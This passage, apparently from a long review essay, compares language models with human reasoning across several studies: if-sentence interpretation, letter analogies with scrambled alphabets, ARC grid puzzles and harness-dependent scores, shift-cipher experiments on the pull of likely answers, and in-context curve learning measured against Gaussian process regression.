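Another aim is to match the typical person, which suits an assistant that takes everyday instructions. Someone who says that some of the tests failed usually means that others passed, and an assistant that considers whether all of them failed may waste that person's time. The typical answer is clear for the lawn sentence, but only 57% of people gave the majority answer for the pizza sentence, so a single answer poorly represents how people read it.

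Researchers who use models in place of survey participants have a third aim, matching the spread of human answers. On the pizza sentences, such a model would say "yes" in 57% of runs. If all other answers count as the same answer, it would agree with a randomly chosen person 0.57² + 0.43², or about 51%, of the time. A model that always said "yes" would agree 57% of the time, so matching the human spread more closely lowers agreement with individual people.

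Models have done poorly at this third aim. *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026) reports that models' judgements of a conclusion's likelihood almost never vary as much as people's. Raising the randomness setting often made models produce endless strings of random tokens before it produced human-like variety. Combining several models' answers helped, but the combined answers still differed from people's more than one group of people differed from another. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that writing out reasoning generally brought models' answers closer to the spread of people's answers, though not on every measure.

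Morosi and colleagues claim that models are rigid because they apply one reading to every sentence, but they compare individual models with an average over 313 people. That average would be the same whether 57% of people always said "yes" to the pizza sentences and the rest never did, or everybody wavered. Each participant answered three critical items of each type, so the published data could show how many people were as rigid as the models.

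## Letter analogies and grid puzzles

If abc becomes abd, what does pqrs become? Most people answer pqrt, because the last letter of abc moved one step along the alphabet. But pqrd also fits the example, if the rule is to replace the last letter with d. As with if-sentences, the expected answer depends on what people tend to agree on. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles as a simple setting for studying analogy. Since 2022, researchers have used them to argue about whether language models can reason by analogy or only continue familiar sequences.

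### Scrambled alphabets

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave letter puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. Simple puzzles changed a string in one of six ways, such as adding the next letter or sorting the letters. Harder ones also altered the second string, for example by doubling each letter or reversing the order. GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students'. If the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right about 64% of the time. GPT-3 and the students also tended to struggle with the same kinds of puzzle (correlation 0.7). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 could solve a broad range of new analogy problems without training on them.

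The alphabet appears in order all over the internet, so a model might do well on letter analogies just by continuing sequences it has often seen. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tested GPT models with a scrambled alphabet, and the models did worse. In a footnote, they declined to endorse the assumption that human standards suit language models, adopting it only for the sake of argument.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a larger test with 263 people and three GPT models. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places in the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the new alphabet alongside each puzzle. On simple puzzles, people did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially the symbols. Across all alphabets, people got 75.4% of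 the simple puzzles right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. On the hardest puzzles, people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%.

Lewis and Mitchell also varied the digit matrices, another of the original tests. Each matrix is a three-by-three grid of digits with one missing, such as 2 2 2, then 5 5 5, then 6 6 and a blank. In the original test, the blank was always in the last position.

| Digit matrices | People | GPT-4 |
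|---|---|---|
| Blank in the last place | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Blank in a random place | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

GPT-4 scored higher than people on the original grid puzzles, which have the blank at the end, but much lower than people when the blank was moved. This is plausibly because filling a blank at the end amounts to continuing a text, as in pre-training. The blank's position barely affects how well people do, so studying human puzzle-solving would not have suggested moving it.

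### Counting in a test of analogy

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied that scrambled alphabets test counting, which language models were known to do badly. In one of their puzzles, "q a h v" becomes "q a h m", and the solver has to change "k w b f" in the same way. The answer is "k w b t", because in the scrambled alphabet m comes two places after v, and t comes two places after f. To find these letters, the solver has to keep track of positions in an unfamiliar list of 26.

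When given the puzzles, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code wrote short programs to look up the letters' positions, although nobody had told it to. Its error counts imply that it solved 40 of 60 puzzles when the letters were one step apart and 30 of 60 when they were two steps apart. Its results did not differ significantly from those of about 200 people (p = 0.496), while GPT-4 without code did much worse. But with only 120 puzzles, the model's score has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, so the study could have missed a modest difference.

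The version of GPT-4 with code could also write out its reasoning, while the version without code was prompted to give only the answer, so some of the improvement may have come from the reasoning. The best evidence for the counting explanation is a set of ten puzzles on which the model with code still got nine wrong. The one it got right was the only one where it had used code to measure the step between letters.

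Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection and checked whether the models could name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet. The models mostly could. A one-step puzzle needs no more counting than that, although doing it once on request is easier than doing it inside a larger problem. Difficulty with counting also doesn't explain the results on the digit matrices, since GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked.

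The exchange showed that a low score on scrambled alphabets is poor evidence that a model cannot draw analogies, and that GPT-3's higher scores than the undergraduates' were a poor guide to how models would handle small changes to the puzzles. It did not establish whether models and people solve the puzzles in the same way. The models tested date from 2022 to early 2024. Many later models routinely write out their reasoning and run code, so the conditions under which GPT-4's scores recovered are now fairly ordinary.

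### Six principles from the study of babies and animals

Child psychologists are used to arguments of this kind. In 2007 one team reported that babies prefer a puppet that helps another climb a hill over one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes, and found that babies tended to choose whichever puppet was paired with the bouncing. The first team responded with new experiments. In 2024 a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

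Mitchell tells this story in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* and draws six principles for testing AI from such research:

1. Beware of your own tendency to see human qualities in other systems.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments for the alternatives.
3. Vary the test items to see whether success survives.
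4. Be curious about how the system gets its answers.
5. Distinguish performance from competence.
6. Analyse the errors, and take negative results seriously.

Mitchell considers the second perhaps the most important and says AI researchers largely ignore it. The fifth helps prevent both overestimating and underestimating a machine, while the first helps prevent only overestimating it.

### Puzzles built on what children know

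The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019, is a more ambitious test of the same skill. Each puzzle gives a few examples, each showing a coloured grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to cut out whatever lies inside the largest rectangle.

Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. Ordinary exams are unsuitable because they reward what a candidate already knows. He therefore restricted the puzzles to what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge: that the world contains lasting objects, that small quantities can be compared, and that shapes have properties such as symmetry and an inside. Psychologists disagree about whether babies are born with these concepts, but people acquire them early, and schooling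 should give nobody much advantage. Chollet argued that this restriction allows fair comparisons between people and machines.

Grid puzzles are a fairer test than a bar exam, but people still have an advantage. They see a red square at a glance, whereas most evaluations give a model rows of digits from 0 to 9, each standing for a color, such as 2 for red. A low score could mean that a model cannot work out new rules, or only that it has trouble finding squares among digits.

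Scores on the ARC puzzles were low for years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved about 54%. Then a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reached 88%, at an estimated cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Contest entries nearly solved a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in less than two years. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry's score rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026.

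Some of this progress probably came from practice on similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are ARC's correct color codes, but the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor ARC. A developer can generate millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train a model on them, after which a new puzzle is likely to resemble ones the model has practiced.

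### Right grids and unintended rules

A correct grid does not reveal which rule produced it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues, including Mitchell (2025), therefore asked models to state their rules as well. They tested o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 on ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles about 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". They compared the results with earlier data from people, who had seen the puzzles as pictures and solved 73%.

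When o3 produced the right grid from digits, it stated the intended rule 72.7% of the time, compared with 72.4% for Gemini, 80.3% for Claude and 91.1% for people. The human figure leaves out the 19% of rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. If none of those people had found the intended rule, the human figure would drop to 74%, about level with o3 and Gemini. That assumption is extreme, since someone may know a rule without explaining it clearly, but the real gap could be smaller than it looks.

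Some of the unintended rules depended on the digits that encoded the colours. In one puzzle about "above and below", the solver had to notice which colour was out of place. o3's rule found the cells with the "largest" colour, treating 6 as larger than 2, and spread that colour upwards over the other one. In both examples, the out-of-place colour happened to have the higher number. If the two colours were swapped, o3's rule would pick out the wrong one, while a person would see essentially the same puzzle.

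The next table compares how often each model got the grid right with how often it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The rule figures for digits follow from Beger and colleagues' published breakdown. The models could run code in all these tests.

| Model | Digits: right grid | Digits: intended rule | Images: right grid | Images: intended rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 57.3% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
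| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 46.0% | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 57.5% | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When the grids were presented as digits, accuracy (how often a model produced the right grid) overstated how often o3 and Gemini found the intended rules and slightly understated how often Claude did. With images, accuracy understated this for all three models. They often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place, and a single wrong cell made the answer count as wrong. In a study of abstraction, reading and redrawing the picture is best treated as an auxiliary demand.

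All this assumes that the stated rules can be trusted. Beger and colleagues found that a model's rule matched its grid in more than 90% of cases, which supports that assumption, although a model could still produce the grid in one way and describe it in another. The rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran a sample of 48 items three times, each model's rules got the same classification in all three runs for only 54% to 56% of items. The percentages are therefore a better guide to general tendencies than to how a model solves any particular puzzle.

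In a further experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols such as "&" and "@", much as Lewis and Mitchell had replaced letters. On the original ARC puzzles, the score of GPT-5.2, a newer model, fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. The researchers conclude that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the usual digits. Rows of punctuation may also be harder for a model to process for other reasons. In either case, the symbols carried the same information as the digits, so a pure test of abstraction should have given the same score.

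### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player gets no instructions and no stated goal, and has to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. Thinking between actions doesn't affect the score, so a model can calculate for as long as its budget allows.

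At the launch, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve 100% of the games and that the best models scored below 1%. The human figure means that people can solve every game, not that a typical person solves them all. On ConceptARC, for example, at least one person found the intended rule for 476 of the 480 items, but average accuracy was only 73%.

By September, models had closed most of the gap. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that shows the model each screen and passes on its moves. This harness lets a model keep notes as it plays. With a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, the figure in OpenAI's announcement. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with an adapted harness, as Faisal also reports. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC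 Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes GPT-6 Astra's score to the harness. The harness explains the 37-point gap between the model's two scores. But it does not explain how a model that still needs to work out unfamiliar games scored 62.7% with the standard harness, when the best models had scored below 1% six months earlier.

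The standard score is better for comparing models from different companies because every model gets the same harness. The adapted score is a better guide for someone who will use the model with the adapted harness. Neither score measures the model alone, because a model cannot play without a harness. People can remember why they made their last move, so a harness that preserves a model's earlier reasoning would only remove a handicap. A harness that contained strategies for this type of game would supply part of the solution. This could be tested by giving the adapted harness to a much weaker model. If that model still scored close to zero, the harness could hardly be solving the games by itself.

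In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that the model outperformed people on 96% of levels and wrote itself compact symbolic notes on how each game worked. Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, calls the result impressive but says the key question is how well this ability holds up outside such games.

### When an unhuman rule is a shortcut

People use unintended rules too. Suppose "x k l y w" becomes "x y l k w" in the scrambled alphabet from Webb and colleagues' reply. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the new alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For "h r q a j", sorting gives "j r q a h" and swapping gives "h a q r j". The swap counts as an error, although the example doesn't rule it out. Answers that followed valid alternative rules like this made up 46% of the errors by GPT-4 with code,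 and 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

An unintended rule can also be good. In a ConceptARC puzzle about "inside and outside", Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touches a black area that extends to the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues classify this as a stand-in for the concept of containment. But being connected to the edge is a reasonable definition of being outside, and it works for containers of any shape. Rejecting it because people don't think that way would be mechanistic chauvinism. The rule would fail, however, on a solid three-by-three magenta block outside the container, because the middle cell touches only magenta and so wouldn't be erased.

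A better way to separate shortcuts from unfamiliar abilities is to check whether a rule carries over to new cases, particularly cases that differ in ways the task treats as irrelevant. o3's "largest colour" rule fails as soon as the colours change, so by this test it is a shortcut. Gemini's rule still works with new colours, sizes and shapes and fails only on thick blocks, so it counts as a somewhat flawed general method. The test applies equally to people, and it doesn't require anyone to decide how human a rule is.

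The new cases have to be well chosen. If a shortcut gives the wrong answer on a share d of possible grids, the chance that n random grids will expose it is

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

When d is 5%, testing on ten grids will reveal the shortcut only about 40% of the time. In one ConceptARC puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude identified the bottom shape as the one that filled the least of its surrounding rectangle. That rule would also have worked on the puzzle's other test grids. Exposing it requires a grid whose bottom shape is densely filled.

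*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) ran this kind of test on 1,600 puzzles, using a program that generates new puzzles and as many grids as needed for each. Models received three examples and ten test grids per puzzle. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93.2% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.2%. It solved 63.5% of all grids, and if those successes had been spread at random across the grids, it would have solved all ten in about 1% of puzzles. It had therefore evidently found reliable rules for some of the puzzles.

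A solver who knew every rule but slipped on one grid in twenty would complete all ten only 60% of the time, so the low figure for all ten grids doesn't mean that the other rules were shortcuts. People slip too, and without human results on the same ten grids, it is hard to tell how many of Qwen's failures were slips.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network, with about 18 million weights and no language, only on these puzzles. It solved all ten grids in 2% of the puzzles when given three examples of each rule, and in 58.3% when given 24, well ahead of Qwen. A small statistical learner can therefore acquire rules that carry over, provided it gets enough examples. Chollet measures intelligence by how few examples a system needs, so by his measure the network did poorly even when its rules were good.

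Mondorf and colleagues found that puzzles with similar operations, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity inside Qwen even when the grids looked different. The activity grouped more strongly by operation than by the 16 concepts around which people had designed the test. Qwen may therefore sort the puzzles by abstractions of its own, but the researchers have not shown that it uses these abstractions to find answers. They suggest testing this by altering the activity, as in the Othello experiment.

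## Ciphers that are harder when the answer is an unlikely sentence

Lewis and Mitchell lowered GPT-4's score on digit matrices by moving the blank, a change that barely affects people. A researcher could try endless changes of this kind, and knowing how people solve the puzzles is little help in predicting which ones will matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, proposed working this out from how developers train models. They predicted that a model would make more mistakes when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even in decoding a cipher, where the likelihood of the answer should make no difference.

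### From the training problem to the errors

The approach comes from biology and psychology. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as computational-level analysis, which identifies the problem a system solves but not how the system solves it. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that buries thousands of seeds a year and digs them up months later, does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that relies much less on buried food. Someone who knew only how the two birds feed could have predicted this difference. A system's history can also cause problems when it takes on new work. Biologists blame some human back pain on a spine that evolved for walking on four legs.

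A language model's problem, for most of its training, is to predict the next word of internet text. From this McCoy and colleagues derived three influences on its accuracy:

- **How common the task is.** The training text contains more examples of common tasks, so the model should do them better than rare tasks that are no more complex.
- **How probable the answer is.** A model that is at all unsure should lean towards likely text.
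- **How probable the input is.** This should matter less, because models can often handle inputs they have never seen.

These influences would be unsurprising in a model writing a story, but McCoy and colleagues predict them even in tasks with a single right answer that a simple procedure always finds. They claim only that some cases are harder for models than others, not that models cannot do the harder ones. They could therefore use plain prompts, as long as they used the same kind for both cases being compared.

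### The cipher experiment

A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 1, "How are you?" becomes "Ipx bsf zpv?" People on online forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers and puzzle hints. Explanations of ciphers tend to use a shift of 1, because it is the simplest, or 3, because Julius Caesar used it. The other 22 shifts are rare.

McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They made less likely versions by replacing some words with improbable ones of the same length, as in "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" They then scrambled the word order of those versions to make very unlikely sentences, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three sets by shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4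 to decode them, stating the shift and giving one worked example. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the scrambled ones.

The choice of shift mattered even more. On ordinary sentences, GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3 and about 50% with a shift of 13, but only 2% with a shift of 2 and less than 3% with any other rare shift. A person who can count back one letter and three letters can also count back two, so someone designing a test for people would have no reason to check a shift of 2 separately. GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with 13, which fits the prediction less well, because 13 was by far the most common shift in a large sample of web text. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have had a different mix of documents from that sample.

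GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks:

| Task | Common task or likely answer | Rare task or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Answer is an ordinary sentence: 97% | Answer is a scrambled sentence: 53% |
| Join letters from seven words | First letters: 76% | Second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |
| Multiply and add | × 9/5, + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit): 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |

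Sorting backwards might be inherently harder, so the researchers also tested numbers. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions (82% and 80%). The tasks with letters might also have tested spelling, since models read tokens rather than individual letters, but GPT-4 correctly spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words.

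The answer to a counting task can be a common number or a rare one. GPT-4 answered 30 when shown 30 letters, but also when shown 29, which is a much less common number in text. Small numbers are more common than large ones, so the researchers needed to separate the effect of frequency from that of size. They picked numbers that appear at least twice as often as the numbers one or two higher or lower, and compared each with those neighbours. The common numbers and their neighbours had the same average size, and the models were still much more accurate on the common numbers.

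The *PNAS* version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped...* (2024), extended the tests to five models. Claude 3 also decoded some rare shifts well, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but it still did better with a shift of 13 than with neighbouring shifts. The probability of the input had little or no effect on most tasks. The main exception was giving the birthdays of public figures, which a model can give correctly only if they were in its training data.

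### How a likely wrong answer wins

McCoy and colleagues explain the effect of likely answers with Bayes' rule. For a given coded message, the probability of each possible answer is proportional to

P(message | answer) × P(answer)

The first factor is how well the answer fits the message under the cipher. The second, called the prior, is how likely the answer is as text before anyone looks at the message. For a perfect decoder, every wrong answer has a fit of 0, so the prior makes no difference. A neural network is rarely that certain and usually gives wrong answers some probability.

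Suppose, with invented figures, that the true sentence is an odd one with a prior of 10⁻¹² and a fit of 0.99. A more ordinary sentence that differs by a letter or two has a prior of 10⁻⁹ and a fit of only 0.01. Multiplying gives

- true sentence: 0.99 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 10⁻¹²
- near miss: 0.01 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹¹

The near miss is about ten times likelier than the true sentence, even though the model has deciphered the text almost perfectly. If the ordinary sentence had been the true one, and the right and wrong answers had fit the cipher as well as they do here, the ordinary sentence would have been about 100,000 times likelier than the other.

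This is an idealisation. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a model should behave somewhat like a system that calculates a prior and a fit, not that it actually calculates them. A real model also writes its answer one token at a time rather than weighing up whole sentences.

Even so, the calculation predicts which mistakes a model will make as well as how many. To test this, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to an unlikely word with similar spelling, then encoded the result. Both GPT models gave the original, likelier sentence more often than the correct one. Where names "were chanted for security reasons", GPT-4 wrote that they were changed, and it turned a bridge of their "owl" into a bridge of their "own". With rare shifts, the model is poor at estimating how well any answer fits the encoded text, so its output should depend almost entirely on the prior. For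 example, given a sentence about a professor who founded a newspaper, encoded with a shift of 10, GPT-4 answered "To be or not to be".

A preference for likely words doesn't explain some errors. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as the less common word "decryption", apparently because the instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding.

A later paper, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024), shows more precisely where likely words gain their advantage. In its experiment, GPT-4 decoded single words by writing down each letter and then the whole word. A model influenced by probability might write S, T, A and Z and then answer "STAY". The next table gives the results for a shift of 4, with 100 words in each group.

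| Words to decode | All letters right in the steps | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| Common words, such as "mariner" | 26 | 53 |
| Nonsense, such as "xcbrouw" | 21 | 8 |

GPT-4 worked out the letters about equally well in both groups. The large difference appeared only when it put the letters together. On common words, nearly two thirds of its right answers followed steps that contained a mistake, so its bias towards likely words helped it more often than it hurt.

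The same experiment also partly supports the comparison with human reasoning. GPT-4's accuracy fell as the number of places to count increased, and recovered for shifts near 26, where counting forwards is quicker. A person who sometimes miscounts would probably show much the same pattern. But accuracy jumped at 13, the shift that needs the most counting, presumably because GPT-4 had seen it so often. When Prabhakar and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same task with numbers in place of letters, it scored nearly perfectly. They conclude that it was using a real but error-prone procedure, mixed with memorisation and a bias towards likely words.

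Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) tried to measure a prior directly in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*. They gave small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Every shift fits a random string equally well, so any preference must come from the model. All three models favoured some shifts over others. One Gemma model strongly favoured a single shift, which the researchers think may reflect Caesar's use of a shift of 3. The researchers too use Bayes' rule to summarise behaviour, without assuming that models apply it internally.

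### What changed with reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released as a preview in September 2024, was a good test of the theory because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train it to reason before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of their experiments on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* The model was still more accurate when the answer was more likely. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

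The effect of rare tasks had mostly disappeared in o1. GPT-4 scored 3% when joining the second letters of words, while o1 scored 99.9%, almost matching its 100% for first letters. Scores this close to perfect can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was much better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It decoded ciphers with shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answer was a likely sentence, but did better with 13 when the answer was an unlikely one.

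Part of the effect now appeared in the length of o1's reasoning rather than its accuracy. OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought but reported how many tokens it contained. In all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 tended to use more tokens for unlikely answers. It also used far more on the rare versions of the cipher and letter-joining tasks, though its accuracy was almost the same as on the common versions. In the other three pairs of tasks, the rare version used no more tokens. Extra length is weaker evidence of a nonhuman method than extra errors, since people would also take longer to pick out second letters.

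Other evidence from after 2024 is less direct. Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o, which lacks o1's reasoning training but wrote out its steps when decoding. With a shift of 3, it decoded all 25 texts made of real words and 28% of those made of nonsense words. With a shift of 9, it decoded 68% of the real-word texts and 32% of the nonsense ones. They suggest that GPT-4o had memorised how common words look when encoded. That could explain the perfect score at 3, but is less convincing at 9, a shift that rarely appears online. A preference for likely answers would produce a gap between real and nonsense words at both shifts.

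*Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a way to automatically generate better instructions for models. The instructions helped most with the less common shifts, so models still had more trouble with those shifts. They also improved the results of weaker reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini on its low setting. In *CipherBank* (2025), a set of harder decryption problems, models often got names wrong, and names are hard to guess from context. One wrong answer was a stock American address, 123 Main St in New York, with the phone number 555-1234. As with the line from Shakespeare, this looks like what a model writes when it can't decode the message.

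The size of the effect in o1 is a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. Many current models can run code, and a few lines of code can decode any shift cipher, however unlikely the sentence. McCoy and colleagues noticed that a version of GPT-4 with code did much better. The effect is more likely to persist in tasks that no short program can do, such as transcribing a handwritten letter in which the writer meant an unlikely word like "owl".

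### Do people do the same?

People are also influenced by probability. They recognise common words faster and more accurately than rare ones, and proofreaders miss errors because they see the word they expect. Someone decoding a cipher by hand might well guess the last letter after reaching "a bridge of their ow". McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that people do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. Because the researchers did not test people on the same tasks, they make no strong claim that the three influences set models apart. They only suspect that people are less sensitive to these influences, since people can hold a general procedure in mind and apply it to any shift.

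The objection is much stronger for likely answers than for common tasks. People make mistakes like reading "owl" as "own", and they would probably also decode ordinary sentences more accurately than scrambled ones, because slips are easier to notice when the result should make sense. Scoring 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2 is unlike these human errors. A forum user who can read the 13-place cipher at sight would be slow with a shift of 12, but would not answer with a famous quotation instead.

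McCoy and colleagues still want to compare models with people, but they recommend first finding out what a model's errors depend on and then asking whether people's errors depend on the same things. Their own work covers only the first step. A task often has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. When a model gets the answer right, it matches people automatically, and a test written for people is mostly designed to catch the mistakes that people make.

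### When training rewards right answers

Another objection is that developers have changed what models are trained to do. *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes o1's improvement partly to a shift from only minimising prediction errors towards maximising reward. McCoy and colleagues set aside later training stages in their original study because next-word prediction took up most of a model's training. A reward for correct decoding doesn't depend on how common the sentence is, so it should train a model to read the cipher more exactly. If such training cut the near miss's fit from 0.01 to 0.0001 in the worked example, the true sentence would be about ten times as probable as the near miss, with both priors unchanged.

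McCoy and colleagues reply that their method was never limited to next-word prediction and that a full analysis has to include every kind of training a model has had. They say o1 did well on these tasks because OpenAI had trained it to reason, and still favoured likely answers because it had probably also learned to predict text. This is reasonable, but researchers could explain any result this way by attributing successes to one influence and failures to the other, so they need to predict in advance which will be stronger. This has become harder for outsiders because they can count the ciphers in a sample of web text but usually can't see which problems a company used for reinforcement learning.

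The *PNAS* paper also concedes that training on something other than next-word prediction could produce similar results. Any system that models text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sentence is, and almost any statistical learner would do better on tasks it had seen more often. If so, reinforcement learning should produce its own frequency effect, and models should do best on the kinds of problem their developers chose for practice.

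## Learning a curve from examples, measured against regression

McCoy and colleagues could predict which version of a task a model would find harder, but not how large its mistakes would be. Tasks with numerical answers allow a more exact comparison. Researchers can generate problems by a random process they control, calculate the smallest average error any method could achieve, and measure how close a language model's error comes to that minimum. One such task is learning a curve from examples in the prompt.

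### Two predictions from two points

Suppose an input of 0 gave an output of 1, and an input of 2 gave an output of 3. Nearest-neighbour prediction copies the output of the closest example, so for an input of 0.5 it predicts 1, because 0.5 is closer to 0 than to 2.

Regression means estimating a numerical output from inputs, as in drawing a line of best fit. Gaussian process regression does this without assuming that the line is straight. It starts from a probability distribution over possible curves, gives less weight to those that fit the examples badly, and predicts the average of what remains. The distribution depends on a kernel, a formula for how strongly two outputs are related when their inputs are a distance d apart. A common choice is

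k(d) = exp(−d²/2)

which is 1 at a distance of 0, 0.61 at 1 and 0.14 at 2. This kernel describes smooth curves, on which neighbouring outputs are nearly equal and distant ones nearly unrelated. The method also needs a figure for noise, the random error in each measured output. Let its variance σ² be 0.1.

The prediction at a new input x is

m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of known outputs, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and each example, and K is the table of kernel values between the examples themselves. The term σ²I adds the noise variance to the diagonal of that table. In effect, the formula gives each example a weight and adds up the weighted outputs. At x = 0.5, the examples are 0.5 and 1.5 away, with kernel values of 0.882 and 0.325. They are 2 apart from each other, with a kernel value of 0.135. The weights solve

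1.1 w₁ + 0.135 w₂ = 0.882

0.135 w₁ + 1.1 w₂ = 0.325

which gives about 0.78 and 0.20. The prediction is therefore 0.78 × 1 + 0.20 × 3, or about 1.38. The method also gives a standard deviation for the height of the curve at that point, here about 0.5.

The prediction depends as much on the kernel as on the examples. At x = 4, this regression predicts only 0.36, because neither example is close and the prediction falls back towards 0, the average output assumed at the start. Most people would continue the line and answer 5.

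### Qwen3 between the two methods

In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) compared Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights against these two methods. They drew 200 random curves from each of four kernels. Two were of the smooth type above, with different length scales, which set how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs stop being related. The other two, called Matérn ½ kernels, produce curves that are jagged at every scale, like a chart of a share price. The researchers told each model that it was a number predictor, gave it up to 49 noisy examples and asked it to reply with only the output at a new input.

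The upper reference was the error of nearest-neighbour prediction, which only looks up the closest example. The lower reference was the error of Gaussian process regression with the kernel that had generated the curves. If the regression has the right kernel and noise level, no other method can have a smaller average error.

The models' errors were generally well below those of the nearest-neighbour reference and approached those of the regression as the number of examples grew. The two larger models did better than the smallest but did not differ significantly from each other. Errors were about the same when each output depended on four input numbers instead of one. On curves with short length scales, the models beat the regression after a few examples. If the regression's error were a true lower limit, the models could have beaten it only by chance, so either they did or the regression's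 settings were slightly off.

Other model families did much worse. Among the Llama models, only the 70-billion-weight model occasionally beat the nearest neighbour. Mistral's models did very poorly, and its 24-billion-weight model seemed worse than its 7-billion-weight one. Google's Gemma 3 models did better than either family. The paper's abstract refers to language models in general, but the close match with regression was found mainly in Qwen3.

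### What each reference rules out

A model that only copied the closest example would do no better than the upper reference, so Qwen3 must be combining information from several examples. Copying still works fairly well when there are many examples. The closest example's input is then almost the same as the new input, and the remaining error comes from the noise in two measurements instead of one. This makes the average error √2, or about 1.4, times that of someone who knows the curve exactly, so the two references are close together when there are enough examples.

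The formula that Akata and colleagues print for the upper reference seems to lack a square root. If the closest example is a distance d away, the difference between the two noisy outputs has variance

V(d) = 2σ_f² + 2σ_ε² − 2k(d)

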